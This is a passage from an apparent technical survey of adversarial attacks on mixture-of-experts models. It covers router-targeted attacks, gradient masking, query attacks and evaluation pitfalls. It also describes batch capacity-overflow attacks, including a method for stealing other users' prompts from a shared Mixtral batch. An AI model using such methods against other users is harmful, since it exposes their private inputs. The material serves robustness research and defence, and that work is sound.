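$$\text{experts only: } \sum_i a_i(x)\, f_i(x+\delta)$$

$$\text{router only: } \sum_i a_i(x+\delta)\, f_i(x)$$

The second attack pretends that the router still sees the clean image, and the third pretends that the experts do. The evaluation then feeds the finished image to the complete model in every case. These are the results, in percent, for models with ordinary training, whose clean accuracy was 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 82.1% on TinyImageNet:

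| Data and attack | Whole model | Experts only | Router only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 52.54 | 3.11 | 54.67 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 14.25 | 2.95 | 55.20 |
| TinyImageNet, PGD | 34.53 | 29.21 | 59.00 |
| TinyImageNet, AutoAttack | 14.24 | 26.11 | 58.95 |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues concluded that the experts are much more vulnerable than the router. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the router attack, which is optimized as if every expert still received the clean image. The search can therefore make progress only by switching to an expert that gets the clean image wrong.

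The first two columns matter more for gradient masking. Both attacks have the same budget and are tested on the complete model, so a thorough search over the whole model should lower accuracy at least as much as a search that ignores part of it. On CIFAR-10, the model still classified 52.5% of images correctly under PGD on the whole model, but only 3.1% under PGD on the experts alone. For at least 49% of the images, then, the whole-model attack failed to find a harmful input that existed within the budget. The two attacks differ only in whether they account for the router's response, so that response must have misdirected PGD's search.

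The paper acknowledges that top-1 selection can make gradient attacks fail. To get round this, the team computed the attack on a smooth version of the mixture that runs all four experts, and tested the result on the real model. Robust accuracy fell only to 46.0%, so hard selection cannot fully explain why the attacks fail. The router may also have changed experts during the attack, so that successive steps worked against different networks. Fixing the gate weights would prevent this, but the team did not track which experts the attack passed through.

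The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the 52.54% figure also appears as the PGD score of a different, adversarially trained model, which may be a copying error. But AutoAttack shows the same ordering on CIFAR-10, with 14.3% for the whole model and 3.0% for the experts. On TinyImageNet the gap under PGD is much smaller, and AutoAttack does the most damage when aimed at the whole model.

### Training the next expert in line

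Ordinary adversarial training raised the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under an attack on the experts from 3.1% to 73.9%, but accuracy under an attack on the whole model was still only 53.7%. Training was also unstable, with clean accuracy dropping by more than 20 points and robust accuracy by more than 10 between epochs 80 and 90. Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute the instability to the router sending attacked images to experts that training had left weak.

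Their remedy adds a term for the expert with the second-highest router weight, $f_2$:

$$\ell_{CE}(F(x+\delta), y) + \beta\, \ell_{KL}\big(f_2(x+\delta), f_2(x)\big).$$

The first part is the usual classification loss on the attacked image. The second penalises differences between $f_2$'s outputs on the attacked and clean images. If an attack pushes the input over the nearest routing boundary, the input reaches an expert that was also trained to resist the attack. Training with this loss raised accuracy under PGD to 69.1%, while clean accuracy fell slightly, from 79.1% to 77.8%. Under AutoAttack the model scored 54.4%, compared with 44.2% for AdvMoE in the same study. Weak PGD therefore does not fully explain the improvement, although PGD overstated the new model's robustness by almost 15 points.

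To recover clean accuracy, the team averaged this robust mixture with an ordinary one, giving the robust one a weight of 0.7. After joint training, the combined model's accuracy was 92.3% on clean images, 74.6% under PGD and 54.6% under AutoAttack.

The last figure overstates the combined model's robustness. When AutoAttack targeted only the ordinary half, the combined model scored 45.6%. On TinyImageNet, it scored 52.9% when the attack targeted the whole model and 28.8% when it targeted only the ordinary half. For a single mixture, the paper measures robustness by the lowest score across the different attacks. The same rule gives the combined model 45.6%, and 28.8% on TinyImageNet.

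### Steering a video model's router

Wang, Liu and colleagues attacked the router more directly in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (ICLR 2026). Their main model labels human actions in short videos. It has four complete video networks as experts, and the router picks one per clip. After adversarial training, the model classified about half of the clean clips correctly.

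The router-only attack pushes the router away from the expert it chose for the clean clip. With plain PGD this did little, leaving accuracy at 42.2% for a budget of 8/255. Adding a term that rewards a large change in output for a small change in input, and a separate step size for each frame, lowered accuracy to 23.5%. Both additions would suit any video model.

The next version also steers the clip towards the expert with the lowest router confidence, on the assumption that this expert handles the clip worst. The model classified 18.1% of clips correctly under this attack, compared with 22.1% under plain PGD on the whole model.

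The joint attack adds the router's loss to the ordinary classification loss and increases both at once. The published comparisons allow its advantage over PGD to be split up:

| Attack on the adversarially trained model, budget 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain PGD on the whole model | 22.09% |
| With the sensitivity term and separate frame steps | 15.05% |
| With a push away from the original expert as well | 7.03% |
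| With steering towards the least confident expert as well | 4.95% |

About 7 of the 17 points gained over PGD come from general improvements to the attack, and about 10 come from targeting the router. Most of those 10 points come from moving the clip off its original route, and only 2 come from steering it to a particular expert.

Models with other defences did even worse. The table below comes from a separate set of runs with the same budget. In it, "adaptive" is a training method that adjusts the attack as training proceeds, and "restoration" adds a network meant to repair attacked videos. The last row is Wang and colleagues' own defence, which trains the router first, then the two experts that the guided router attack favours, and finally the whole model.

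| Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Guided router attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 49.23 | 19.23 | 21.43 | 18.24 | 6.15 |
| Adaptive | 49.67 | 23.08 | 22.20 | 5.93 | 0.00 |
| Restoration | 51.67 | 15.16 | 18.13 | 4.29 | 2.64 |
| Router, experts, then whole model | 54.29 | 36.37 | 34.29 | 51.87 | 33.96 |

The adaptive model kept over 22% accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack but had no robustness against the joint attack. An evaluator who used only the two standard attacks would have ranked it above the model with ordinary adversarial training. The joint attack did barely more damage to the last model than AutoAttack did.

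The standard attacks may have been weaker than they should be. AutoAttack is meant to be a stronger test than PGD, but it did less damage to two of these four models. In a separate experiment on transfer between models, the network used to compute the attacks kept 94.8% accuracy under PGD and 69.4% under single-step FGSM. PGD takes more steps, which should normally make it stronger, so that run was probably badly configured. The joint attack's total lead over the standard attacks is therefore less reliable than the roughly 10 points gained by adding the router terms to an already improved attack.

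Wang and colleagues also did not run the improved attacks, which add a sensitivity term and separate frame steps, on dense video models. They tested those models with PGD and AutoAttack. The two additions might have strengthened the attacks on a dense model just as much, so the study does not show whether the mixture is less robust than a dense model against the best available attack.

### What router attacks imply about masking

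An attack can steer a router by gradient descent only if usable gradients reach the router, and in these video models they clearly did. Like the derivative of the top-k layer, this counts against a literal reading of the suggestion that routing disrupts "gradient flow".

Yet plain PGD still missed many harmful inputs, possibly because the gradient of its objective, the classification loss, does not account for the experts the router did not choose. An attacker can use the router's scores to change the input so that the router selects those experts, but cannot tell from the scores whether selecting them would help the attack.

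The earlier example with 128 inputs shows how much this can matter. PGD on the loss moves every input to the left, away from the harmful expert B, and random restarts almost never reach B. Suppose the router's score for B rises with the average of the inputs. The gradient of that score then has the same sign for all 128 inputs, so an attacker who follows it moves them all to the right. Once the average passes 0.4, the router switches to B, and ordinary PGD can then reach the maximum loss of 1.5.

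If Time-MoE has harmful inputs of this kind, an attack with a router term should do more damage than the plain PGD that the Time-MoE study used. But such an attack would be harder to design for Time-MoE than for the video model. The video model has four experts and makes one routing decision per clip, so an attacker can try each expert in turn. Time-MoE makes 1,536 decisions per input, and nobody knows in advance which combination is harmful.

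This difference is also a reason not to apply the results directly to Time-MoE. In the video and dual-model studies, switching experts replaces an entire network, while in Time-MoE it replaces only part of one layer's contribution at one time point. A router that selects the entire network has a much larger effect on whether harmful inputs are hidden or exposed.

Another objection is that the masking in the video models may come from their training rather than from routing. Those models had all gone through adversarial training or a related defence, and Time-MoE had not. Tramèr and colleagues showed that adversarial training can itself cause gradient masking in a dense classifier. This objection does not apply to the first CIFAR-10 result of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, because that mixture had only ordinary training.

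By contrast, plain PGD reduced the ordinarily trained model of Zhang, Cai and colleagues to 0% accuracy. The model had routers in many layers, but they didn't hide the gradients the attack needed, so sparse routing evidently doesn't mask gradients in every design. One possible explanation is that two slices of the same layer differ less than two complete networks, so crossing a routing boundary changes the loss less, but neither study measured this.

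The first and third views are therefore compatible. A router can steer plain PGD away from harmful inputs and still help a better-informed attacker find them. Routing can also matter for attackers who lack access to the target's gradients. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *MISROUTER* that routing-aware inputs built on open language models transferred to hosted ones.

### When other people's inputs change the route

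Providers usually process many requests together in a batch. In a dense model the other requests do not affect an input's result, but some MoE models limit how many tokens each expert may process per batch. With $N$ experts and a batch of $B$ inputs, each $L$ tokens long, the limit is typically

$$K = \frac{\gamma B L}{N},$$

where $\gamma$ is a setting called the capacity factor. For 16 inputs of 64 tokens, eight experts and $\gamma = 1.25$, each expert accepts 160 tokens. Any others must go to a different expert or skip the experts in that layer, in which case only the residual connection carries them forward.

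*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploits this limit. The attacker submits inputs whose tokens fill the experts that someone else's input would use. Suppose there are two inputs of two tokens each, and two experts that can each accept two tokens. If the attacker's input comes first and sends both its tokens to expert 1, that expert is full. A token from the second input that would have gone to expert 1 is then handled differently, so the output for that input can change even though nobody altered the input itself.

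Hayes and colleagues found suitable inputs by random search, without gradients. The order of the batch mattered because the basic routing method fills places in sequence. When the target came first, the search did not cause an error. Coming first does not always protect the target if each token uses several experts. For example, a layer that assigns every token's first choice before any second choices could give other tokens the places that the target needs for its second choices.

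Mixtral, the open-weight language model in their experiment, has no capacity limit by default and is not vulnerable to this attack. They added a limit for the test, and they describe the practical risk as unclear.

A follow-up by Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, showed that the same dependence can leak information. It used expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. If the attacker correctly guesses a token in another user's prompt, the guess and the real token get equal scores. When an expert has room for only one of them, their order in the batch determines which one it processes, and the attacker can detect the difference by swapping the order.

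The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words in full. But it ran on only the first two blocks of Mixtral, with the router changed to expert choice and its parameters rounded to make ties more likely. The attacker also had a copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch and could make the victim's prompt appear in it repeatedly.

These attacks lie outside the usual definition of adversarial robustness because they don't change the victim's input. A model could resist every perturbation within the budget and still be vulnerable to them. Evaluators who test inputs one at a time could also miss the problem. *Capacity Overflow* (2026), a study of hidden triggers planted in image models, makes this point about audits and recommends testing a range of batch sizes and capacity limits, including settings in which experts overflow.

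### Which current systems have this weakness

Hard capacity limits are no longer the default in at least one major training library. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a default mode that processes every token, with dropping as an option, for instance early in training when the router is still poor. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), models generally performed better without token dropping, although the difference largely disappeared with 1,024 experts.

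The standard design of leading open-weight models doesn't create the dependence either. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Opportunistic Expert Activation* that Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 all use essentially the same top-k set-up, in which a token's own scores determine its experts. A deployed service may depart from this design, depending on the software that runs it, which users generally cannot inspect.

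Methods for running models faster can bring back the dependence that the overflow attack needs. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes capacity limits for models that are already trained, because the most crowded expert delays the others. Dropping 12% of the overloaded tokens made one version of Mixtral 85% faster.

Other methods have no capacity limit but still let the batch influence routing. Generating text is often slow because the hardware has to load the parameters of every expert that any token in the batch needs. Oncescu and colleagues calculate that if 16 tokens each choose 8 of 128 experts at random, with equal probability, the batch needs about 82 experts. Their method guarantees each token only its top few experts and fills its remaining places with experts already loaded for other tokens. On Qwen3-30B, this cut the time spent in MoE layers by 39% with no statistically significant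 loss of accuracy.

A token can also come to depend heavily on its neighbours in the batch. With only three guaranteed experts per token and no borrowing, the model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 80.4% to 51.2%, but borrowing experts restored it to 80.0%. Those tests used ordinary batches. An attacker might remove much of the benefit of borrowing by filling a batch with tokens that need experts unsuited to the target token, although the guaranteed experts would limit the damage.

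More recent methods choose experts for the whole batch. *XShare* (2026) selects a shared set, and *BASE* (2026) fixes the maximum number of experts the hardware may load at each step. Under that maximum, tokens from different users in effect compete for experts, much as they compete for places under a capacity limit.

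## Whether attacks without gradients do better against mixtures of experts

If routing keeps PGD from finding harmful inputs, an attack that doesn't use the gradient may still find them, as SimBA appears to have done on Time-MoE. But query attacks differ in how far they search from the current input, and some stay within the small region that the gradient describes. Few studies of mixtures of experts report separate results for attacks with and without gradients, and their results conflict.

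### How the main query attacks work

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) divides query attacks into score-based attacks, which use the model's numerical outputs, and decision-based attacks, which use only its final answer. A score-based attack on a classifier usually tries to reduce the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. It succeeds when the margin turns negative. On a forecasting model, the attacker can measure how far the forecast has moved.

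ZOO estimates the slope for one input number at a time:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. This takes two queries per number, or $2d$ for a full gradient over $d$ numbers. A one-sided version needs $d + 1$. With a tiny $h$, the usual choice, ZOO measures the same local slope as PGD.

SimBA tests steps of length $\alpha$ along perpendicular directions, using one or two queries per trial, and keeps those that improve the loss. If it uses each direction at most once, $T$ accepted steps move the input a distance of $\alpha\sqrt{T}$, so 100 steps of length 0.2 move it by 2. These steps can bring the input close enough to a distant routing boundary for a single trial to cross it, but only if each step improves the loss.

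SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) and NES (natural evolution strategies) change all the input numbers at once. A common form of the estimate, with $m$ random probes $u_j$, is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{L(x + \sigma u_j) - L(x - \sigma u_j)}{2\sigma}\, u_j .$$

The entries of $u_j$ are Gaussian in NES, and +1 or −1 with equal probability in SPSA. The estimate takes $2m$ queries regardless of the input's dimension. Javeri and colleagues point out, for the Gaussian version, that the attacker in effect follows the gradient of a smoothed loss.

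Square Attack picks a random square patch of an image and moves its pixels to the limit of the perturbation budget. It checks the loss with one query and keeps the change if the loss improves. The patches start large and shrink as the attack proceeds.

Many decision-based attacks start with an input that the model already gets wrong, such as a different picture, and move it towards the original while the answer stays wrong. Halving the interval between a wrongly classified input and a correctly classified one ten times locates the point where the answer changes to within a thousandth of the starting distance. The attacker then tests random inputs around that point to decide which way to move next. Forecasts have no right or wrong label, so an attacker would first have to decide what error counts as a failure.

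| Attack | Distance of one probe | Queries | When a jump at a routing boundary shows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | $h$, on one number | $2d$ per gradient | Almost never, if $h$ is tiny |
| SimBA | $\alpha$, along one direction | 1 or 2 per trial | When one step crosses the boundary |
| SPSA, NES | About $\sigma$ per number | $2m$ per step | When $\sigma$ is large enough for some probes to cross |
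| Square Attack | Up to the full budget, on one patch | 1 per trial | When changing one patch crosses the boundary |
| Decision-based | Starts outside the budget | Often thousands in total | When the jump changes the final answer |

### Why the distance matters more than the label

For SPSA and NES, a general version of the earlier noise calculation shows how strongly the result depends on distance. Suppose that a flat routing boundary lies at a distance $D$ from the input and that the loss jumps by $J$ there. With Gaussian probes, the jump adds a component to the smoothed gradient, at right angles to the boundary, of size

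$$\frac{J}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-D^2/(2\sigma^2)} .$$

This is largest when $\sigma = D$, where it equals $0.24\,J/D$. It drops to $0.013\,J/D$ when $\sigma$ is a third of $D$, and to less than $0.00001\,J/D$ when $\sigma$ is a fifth of $D$. An attacker who uses NES with narrow probes therefore has almost the same blind spot as one who uses PGD, although NES doesn't use the model's gradient.

Random probes are also more likely to cross some boundary than to cross a chosen one. Over 128 numbers, a probe has a length of about $11.3\sigma$, but it typically moves only about $\sigma$ towards any particular flat boundary. In a model with as many routing decisions as Time-MoE, random probes may cross several boundaries that have little effect on the forecast.

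Patches, like wavelets, change neighbouring inputs together. In the earlier example with 128 inputs, Square Attack would need a patch of at least 52 inputs to reach the harmful expert in one trial. Smaller patches pushed in that direction would reduce the loss, so the attack would reject them.

ZOO and PGD both rely on information about how the model behaves very close to the current input, whereas SimBA can test points much farther away. This would explain why SimBA did more damage to Time-MoE than the other two, but a simpler explanation for ZOO's failure is that it used few queries.

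Varying the distances would help separate these explanations. If harmful inputs lie across routing boundaries, then with plenty of queries, a larger $h$ should improve ZOO, and a much smaller $\alpha$ should weaken SimBA even if it is allowed proportionally more steps. This test would again need a dense version of Time-MoE as a control, because long probes can help on any uneven loss surface.

### FGSM, PGD and SPSA on vision transformers

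Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Rethinking Sparse Mixture of Experts from a Unified Perspective*, attacked four vision transformers of about 10 million parameters, which differ in how they match image patches with experts. In token choice, the usual method, each patch goes to its k highest-scoring experts. In expert choice, each expert takes its highest-scoring patches. The paper's own method, USMoE, selects the highest-scoring patch-expert pairs across the whole image. Soft MoE gives every expert weighted mixtures of all the patches, so it has no routing boundaries.

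The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over five image datasets.

| Routing | Clean | PGD | FGSM | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMoE | 75.7 | 46.2 | 39.1 | 63.9 |
| Token choice | 74.4 | 23.4 | 22.2 | 26.2 |
| Expert choice | 74.4 | 45.4 | 37.8 | 62.3 |
| Soft MoE | 70.8 | 45.7 | 36.1 | 50.7 |

The paper gives USMoE's average under FGSM as 43.3%, but its five published scores average 39.1%. The other averages are correct.

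SPSA was the weakest attack on average for every model, the reverse of SimBA's result on Time-MoE. On individual datasets, SPSA beat PGD in five of 20 cases, including three of the four on ImageNet. But FGSM, which is also a gradient attack, beat SPSA in all 20, so no query attack outperformed the best gradient attack. The SPSA results therefore provide no evidence of masking.

FGSM's advantage over PGD is harder to explain. FGSM takes a single step and PGD takes many, yet FGSM lowered accuracy more in 19 of the 20 cases. Athalye and colleagues list this as a symptom of gradient masking, because an attacker using PGD could always take one full-length step instead. Soft MoE shows the same pattern on all five datasets, so selecting experts cannot be the only cause. On the SVHN dataset of street numbers, PGD lowered Soft MoE's accuracy from 94.8% to 91.3%, while FGSM lowered it to 69.2%.

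Poorly chosen attack settings could produce this result in any model. For example, ten PGD steps, each a twentieth of the budget, can move an input at most half the allowed distance, while FGSM moves it the full distance in one step. Do and colleagues don't report the budgets, the number of steps or the number of queries, and the three attacks may have had different budgets. The high accuracy under PGD also suggests a small budget or a weak attack. USMoE kept 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, whereas PGD reduced the ordinarily trained routed model of Zhang, Cai and colleagues to 0%.

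SPSA also seems to have been weak. On CIFAR-100 it lowered USMoE's accuracy only from 66.6% to 65.8%. Too few queries could explain that, but then it would be odd that SPSA beat PGD mainly on ImageNet, whose images usually have far more pixels and so take more queries to attack.

The token-choice scores are even stranger. On CIFAR-10, SPSA cut the token-choice model's accuracy from 88.7% to 33.4% but the expert-choice model's only from 88.9% to 87.0%. On each dataset, the token-choice model's accuracy was similar under all three attacks. Either almost any disturbance ruins this model's accuracy or something went wrong in its evaluation. A test with random noise of the same size would help tell which.

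Do and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why USMoE should route more reliably. If noise changes each router score by at most $\delta$, token choice can pick the wrong expert whenever the top score leads the next by less than $2\delta$. Under USMoE, the wrong patch-expert pair must also outscore pairs from the rest of the image, and pairs from patches without noise are hard to outscore. This protection matters less in these attacks because they can change every patch.

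Other robustness tests use neither gradients nor queries. *MomentumSMoE* (2024), for instance, evaluates a small V-MoE on the fixed image collections ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Like the fixed question sets that Chen and colleagues used, these collections don't show whether PGD missed harmful inputs close to an image.

### A mixture with a randomised gate

*Enhancing the "Immunity" of Mixture-of-Experts Networks for Adversarial Defense* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combines five complete image classifiers as experts. A router weights their outputs, and at test time the model randomly switches the router's parameters so that an attacker has no fixed weights to target. Two extra loss terms encourage the experts to rely on different parts of the image and to focus on stable positions.

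The attacks were FGSM and three iterative methods: PGD, the basic iterative method (BIM) and the momentum iterative method (MIM). BIM resembles PGD without a random start, and MIM carries part of each step's direction into the next. Each iterative attack ran for 20 steps with a budget of 8/255. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, after ordinary training. The plain mixture lacks the extra loss terms. The last two models are other teams' dense networks, which Han and colleagues used for comparison.

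| Model | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, the single expert | 95.0 | 47.6 | 45.4 | 38.1 |
| Plain mixture | 94.7 | 53.3 | 55.5 | 48.4 |
| Immunity | 93.5 | 60.2 | 62.2 | 54.7 |
| RobNets | 92.5 | 50.4 | 55.8 | 46.1 |
| P-DARTS | 94.6 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 37.0 |

FGSM did more damage than BIM to both mixtures, but also to RobNets and P-DARTS, which have no router, so this pattern is not specific to mixtures. BIM did more damage than FGSM to the single GoogLeNet. PGD did the most damage to all five models, so its random start probably helped.

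The single GoogLeNet's score suggests that the attacks were too weak. An undefended classifier should not get 38% of CIFAR-10 images right under 20 steps of PGD with this budget. The attack code may have applied the budget to normalised pixel values. Han and colleagues normalised the images by each colour channel's statistics, and CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the real budget would then have been only about 2/255.

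The random gate is also a problem for PGD, because a step computed with one setting of the gate may not work with the next. Han and colleagues don't report averaging the gradient over several settings, and they ran no query attack. The randomness would affect a query attack too, because two queries with the same input could return different scores.

### Universal and transfer attacks on segmentation models

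*Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* includes no query attack, but its other attacks are a useful check on PGD. It tests eight mixtures built from two network designs, FRRN and DeepLabv3+. In each, the gate weights the outputs of both experts, so there are no routing boundaries. Some mixtures use one weight per expert and others use a separate weight for each class of object. Half add a convolutional layer after the experts' outputs are combined.

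Besides separate attacks on each image, the study included universal attacks, in which one pattern of changes has to work on every image. The table shows some of the DeepLabv3+ results as mean intersection over union, a percentage that measures how well predicted regions match the true ones.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | Universal PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 39.4 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
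| Mixture, one weight per expert | 42.9 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Mixture, one weight per class | 44.4 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Same, with extra layer | 44.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

As expected, PGD did far more damage than FGSM to every model. But the universal pattern did more damage than image-by-image PGD to the two mixtures with weights for each class. The universal pattern fits within the same budget for any single image, so a thorough search of each image should do at least as much damage. PGD therefore probably missed harmful inputs on the last model, which looked the most robust under FGSM and PGD but had the lowest score in the table under the universal attack. All eight mixtures scored lower than the corresponding single network under this attack.

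Gradient masking is one possible cause, because a universal attack combines gradients from many images, which could average out misleading local slopes. But the universal attack may also have had more steps in total, and ten steps per image are few.

The mixtures look better in the transfer results, where the study applied universal patterns computed on one model to the others. Mixtures with the extra layer withstood these patterns better than those without it. Patterns from the motorway expert were weak, but those from the city expert were stronger than those from the single network trained on all the data.

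Weak transfer can mean that the target is robust, that the source model produces poor attacks, or that the two models fail on different inputs. The motorway expert's patterns are an example of poor attacks. The extra layer may be an example of models failing on different inputs, since it makes a mixture less like the networks the attacks came from. The mixtures with this layer and weights for each class resisted transferred patterns but not patterns computed on the mixtures themselves, so resisting transfer does not show that they were robust.

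A useful comparison would apply the same transferred patterns to a dense model that differs from the source model as much as the mixture does. If both resist the patterns equally well, the gate is probably not what makes the mixture resistant.

### Robust CurveMoE and the limits of AutoAttack

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, combine experts that specialise in different kinds of budget. Besides the $\ell_\infty$ norm, they use the $\ell_1$ norm, which limits the sum of all changes, and the $\ell_2$ norm, which limits their overall length. They train one network to withstand $\ell_1$ attacks and another to withstand $\ell_\infty$ attacks, then find a curve between the two sets of parameters along which the model performs well. They take the experts from four points on the curve: the most accurate on clean images and the most robust under each of the three norms. By default, only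 three layers have experts, each with its own top-1 router.

A tolerance setting controls how specialised the experts may be. For each point on the curve, Zhang and Wang take the lowest accuracy under the three norms. A point can supply an expert only if its lowest accuracy is within the tolerance of the highest such value on the curve.

They tested the model with AutoAttack and with a gradient attack that changes the image to shift routing towards the $\ell_1$ expert and increase that expert's loss. The second attack uses $\ell_\infty$-bounded perturbations, which the $\ell_1$ expert may be weak against. Accuracies are in percent.

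| Dataset | Tolerance (points) | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ | Attack steering to the $\ell_1$ expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 19.7 | 14.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 22.3 | 9.7 |
| ImageNet-100 | 2 | 42.0 | 38.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | 10 | 47.5 | 15.7 |

Loosening the tolerance made the model look more robust under AutoAttack but easier to defeat through its routers. At the loosest setting on ImageNet-100, accuracy was 32 points lower under the router attack than under AutoAttack. AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every component attack, including the query-based Square Attack. If both tests used the same budget and scored the complete model, AutoAttack missed harmful inputs for at least 32% of the images.

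The steering attack also removes most of the mixture's advantage over dense models. Two defences that train a single network scored 17.6% and 18.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, and 38.2% and 40.5% on ImageNet-100. When the attack targets its routers, Robust CurveMoE falls below both on CIFAR-100 and only equals the weaker one on ImageNet-100, even with the strict tolerance of 2.

### Why a failed query attack proves little

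The number of inputs limits what a query attack can learn. When the loss is roughly linear around the input, an estimate from $m$ random probes over $d$ numbers has a cosine similarity to the true gradient of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{m + d - 1}},$$

where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. With 100 probes, this is 0.66 for a series of 128 points, 0.18 for a CIFAR image with 3,072 numbers, and 0.03 for a colour image 224 pixels across. A query attack is therefore easier to run well on a forecasting model than on an image classifier. But this can't fully explain SimBA's success on Time-MoE, because PGD generally did more damage to other forecasting models with inputs of the same length.

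The rule for accepting a step can matter just as much. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) ran Square Attack with 2,500 queries against an undefended image classifier, a WideResNet. On images the model had classified correctly, the normal attack lowered accuracy to 1.6%. When the attack sometimes accepted steps that set it back, accuracy fell only to 36.4% or 58.1%, depending on how the attack chose those steps. The model, budget and number of queries were the same, but an evaluator who used only the weakest version might have thought the model fairly robust.

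Some defences are designed to mislead query attacks without making the model more robust. Javeri and colleagues propose one that doesn't change the model or its top answer, but alters the returned probabilities so that their gradient points away from the model's true gradient. On CIFAR-10, it reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% with $\ell_\infty$-bounded perturbations and a limit of 1,000 queries. A white-box attacker with the original model could still find the same adversarial inputs.

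Their theory suggests how this slows a random search. For very short random steps, the true and returned changes in the loss have opposite signs with probability $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle in radians between the true and apparent gradients. In ten traced attacks on CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed around 25 to 28 degrees, so about 15% of the decisions about whether a step helps would be wrong. The formula is less reliable for longer steps because it describes only the slopes at the current point.

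The Dashed Line Defense of Fu and colleagues makes the returned margin discontinuous. It divides the possible margins into intervals, and within each interval the returned value switches repeatedly between two lines. A better attack looks better on one line but worse on the other, so an attacker who accepts only apparent improvements can get stuck. The defended WideResNet kept 72.3% accuracy under the normal Square Attack. Accepting some apparently worse steps lowered this to 60.9%, the lowest result among the tactics tested. The defence doesn't affect decision-based attacks, because the final answers stay the same.

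A router could trap a search in a related way, although its jumps are real changes in the loss. Once an attacker has reached the highest loss nearby under one expert, getting to an expert with a higher loss may require passing through inputs where the loss is lower. SimBA and Square Attack reject steps that lower the loss, so they would get there only if a single step skipped past those inputs. An MoE model can therefore resist both PGD and a query attack without being robust.

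### Results across the studies

Only the studies of Time-MoE and the small vision transformers report separate scores for gradient and query attacks. Their results are opposite, and neither study includes a matched dense model. The studies that used AutoAttack, including the dual-model study of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, give a combined score, which does not show whether the query attack succeeded on any inputs where the gradient attacks failed.

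| Study | Model | Attacks | Most damaging | Dense model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Time-MoE | PGD, ZOO, SimBA | SimBA | Not matched |
| Do and colleagues | Small vision transformers | FGSM, PGD, SPSA | FGSM in 19 of 20 cases | None |
| Puigcerver and colleagues | V-MoE | PGD, AutoPGD | AutoPGD, slightly | Similar clean accuracy |
| Zhang, Cai and colleagues | AdvMoE | PGD, AutoAttack | AutoAttack | Matched network design |
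| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Video mixture | PGD, AutoAttack, router attacks | Joint attack on router and output | Not matched, standard attacks only |
| Zhang and Wang | Robust CurveMoE | AutoAttack, steering attack | Steering attack | Single networks, AutoAttack only |
| Han and colleagues | Immunity | FGSM, BIM, MIM, PGD | PGD | One expert alone |
| *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* | Eight two-expert mixtures | FGSM, PGD, universal, transfer | PGD for six, universal for two (direct attacks) | One network of the experts' design |

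## How gradient masking is told apart from robustness

Telling masking from robustness takes more than comparing query and gradient attacks. Researchers usually also work out why the gradient attack failed, build an attack that avoids the problem, and check whether the new attack finds harmful inputs within the same budget. Many defences that once looked strong have failed this test.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 papers that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on missing, random or unstable gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were versions of adversarial training, and the better of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to about 8/255.

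They also listed five warning signs: a single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one, an attack without gradients does more damage than one with them, an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs, a larger budget does not increase the damage, and random sampling of 100,000 or more points finds harmful inputs where gradient attacks find none.

By 2020 nearly every new defence was tested against an adaptive attack, but the evaluations were still unreliable. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that new defences are still being proposed and then broken.

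### k-winners-take-all, the closest relative of top-k routing

One of the thirteen defences selects values much as a router selects experts. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, changed a network's activation function, the simple function that each layer applies to its outputs. Their version keeps the $k$ largest values in the whole layer and sets the rest to zero:

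$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A tiny change to the input can alter which values the function keeps, making the network's output jump. Xiao and colleagues chose the function for these discontinuities, hoping they would leave attackers without a usable gradient.

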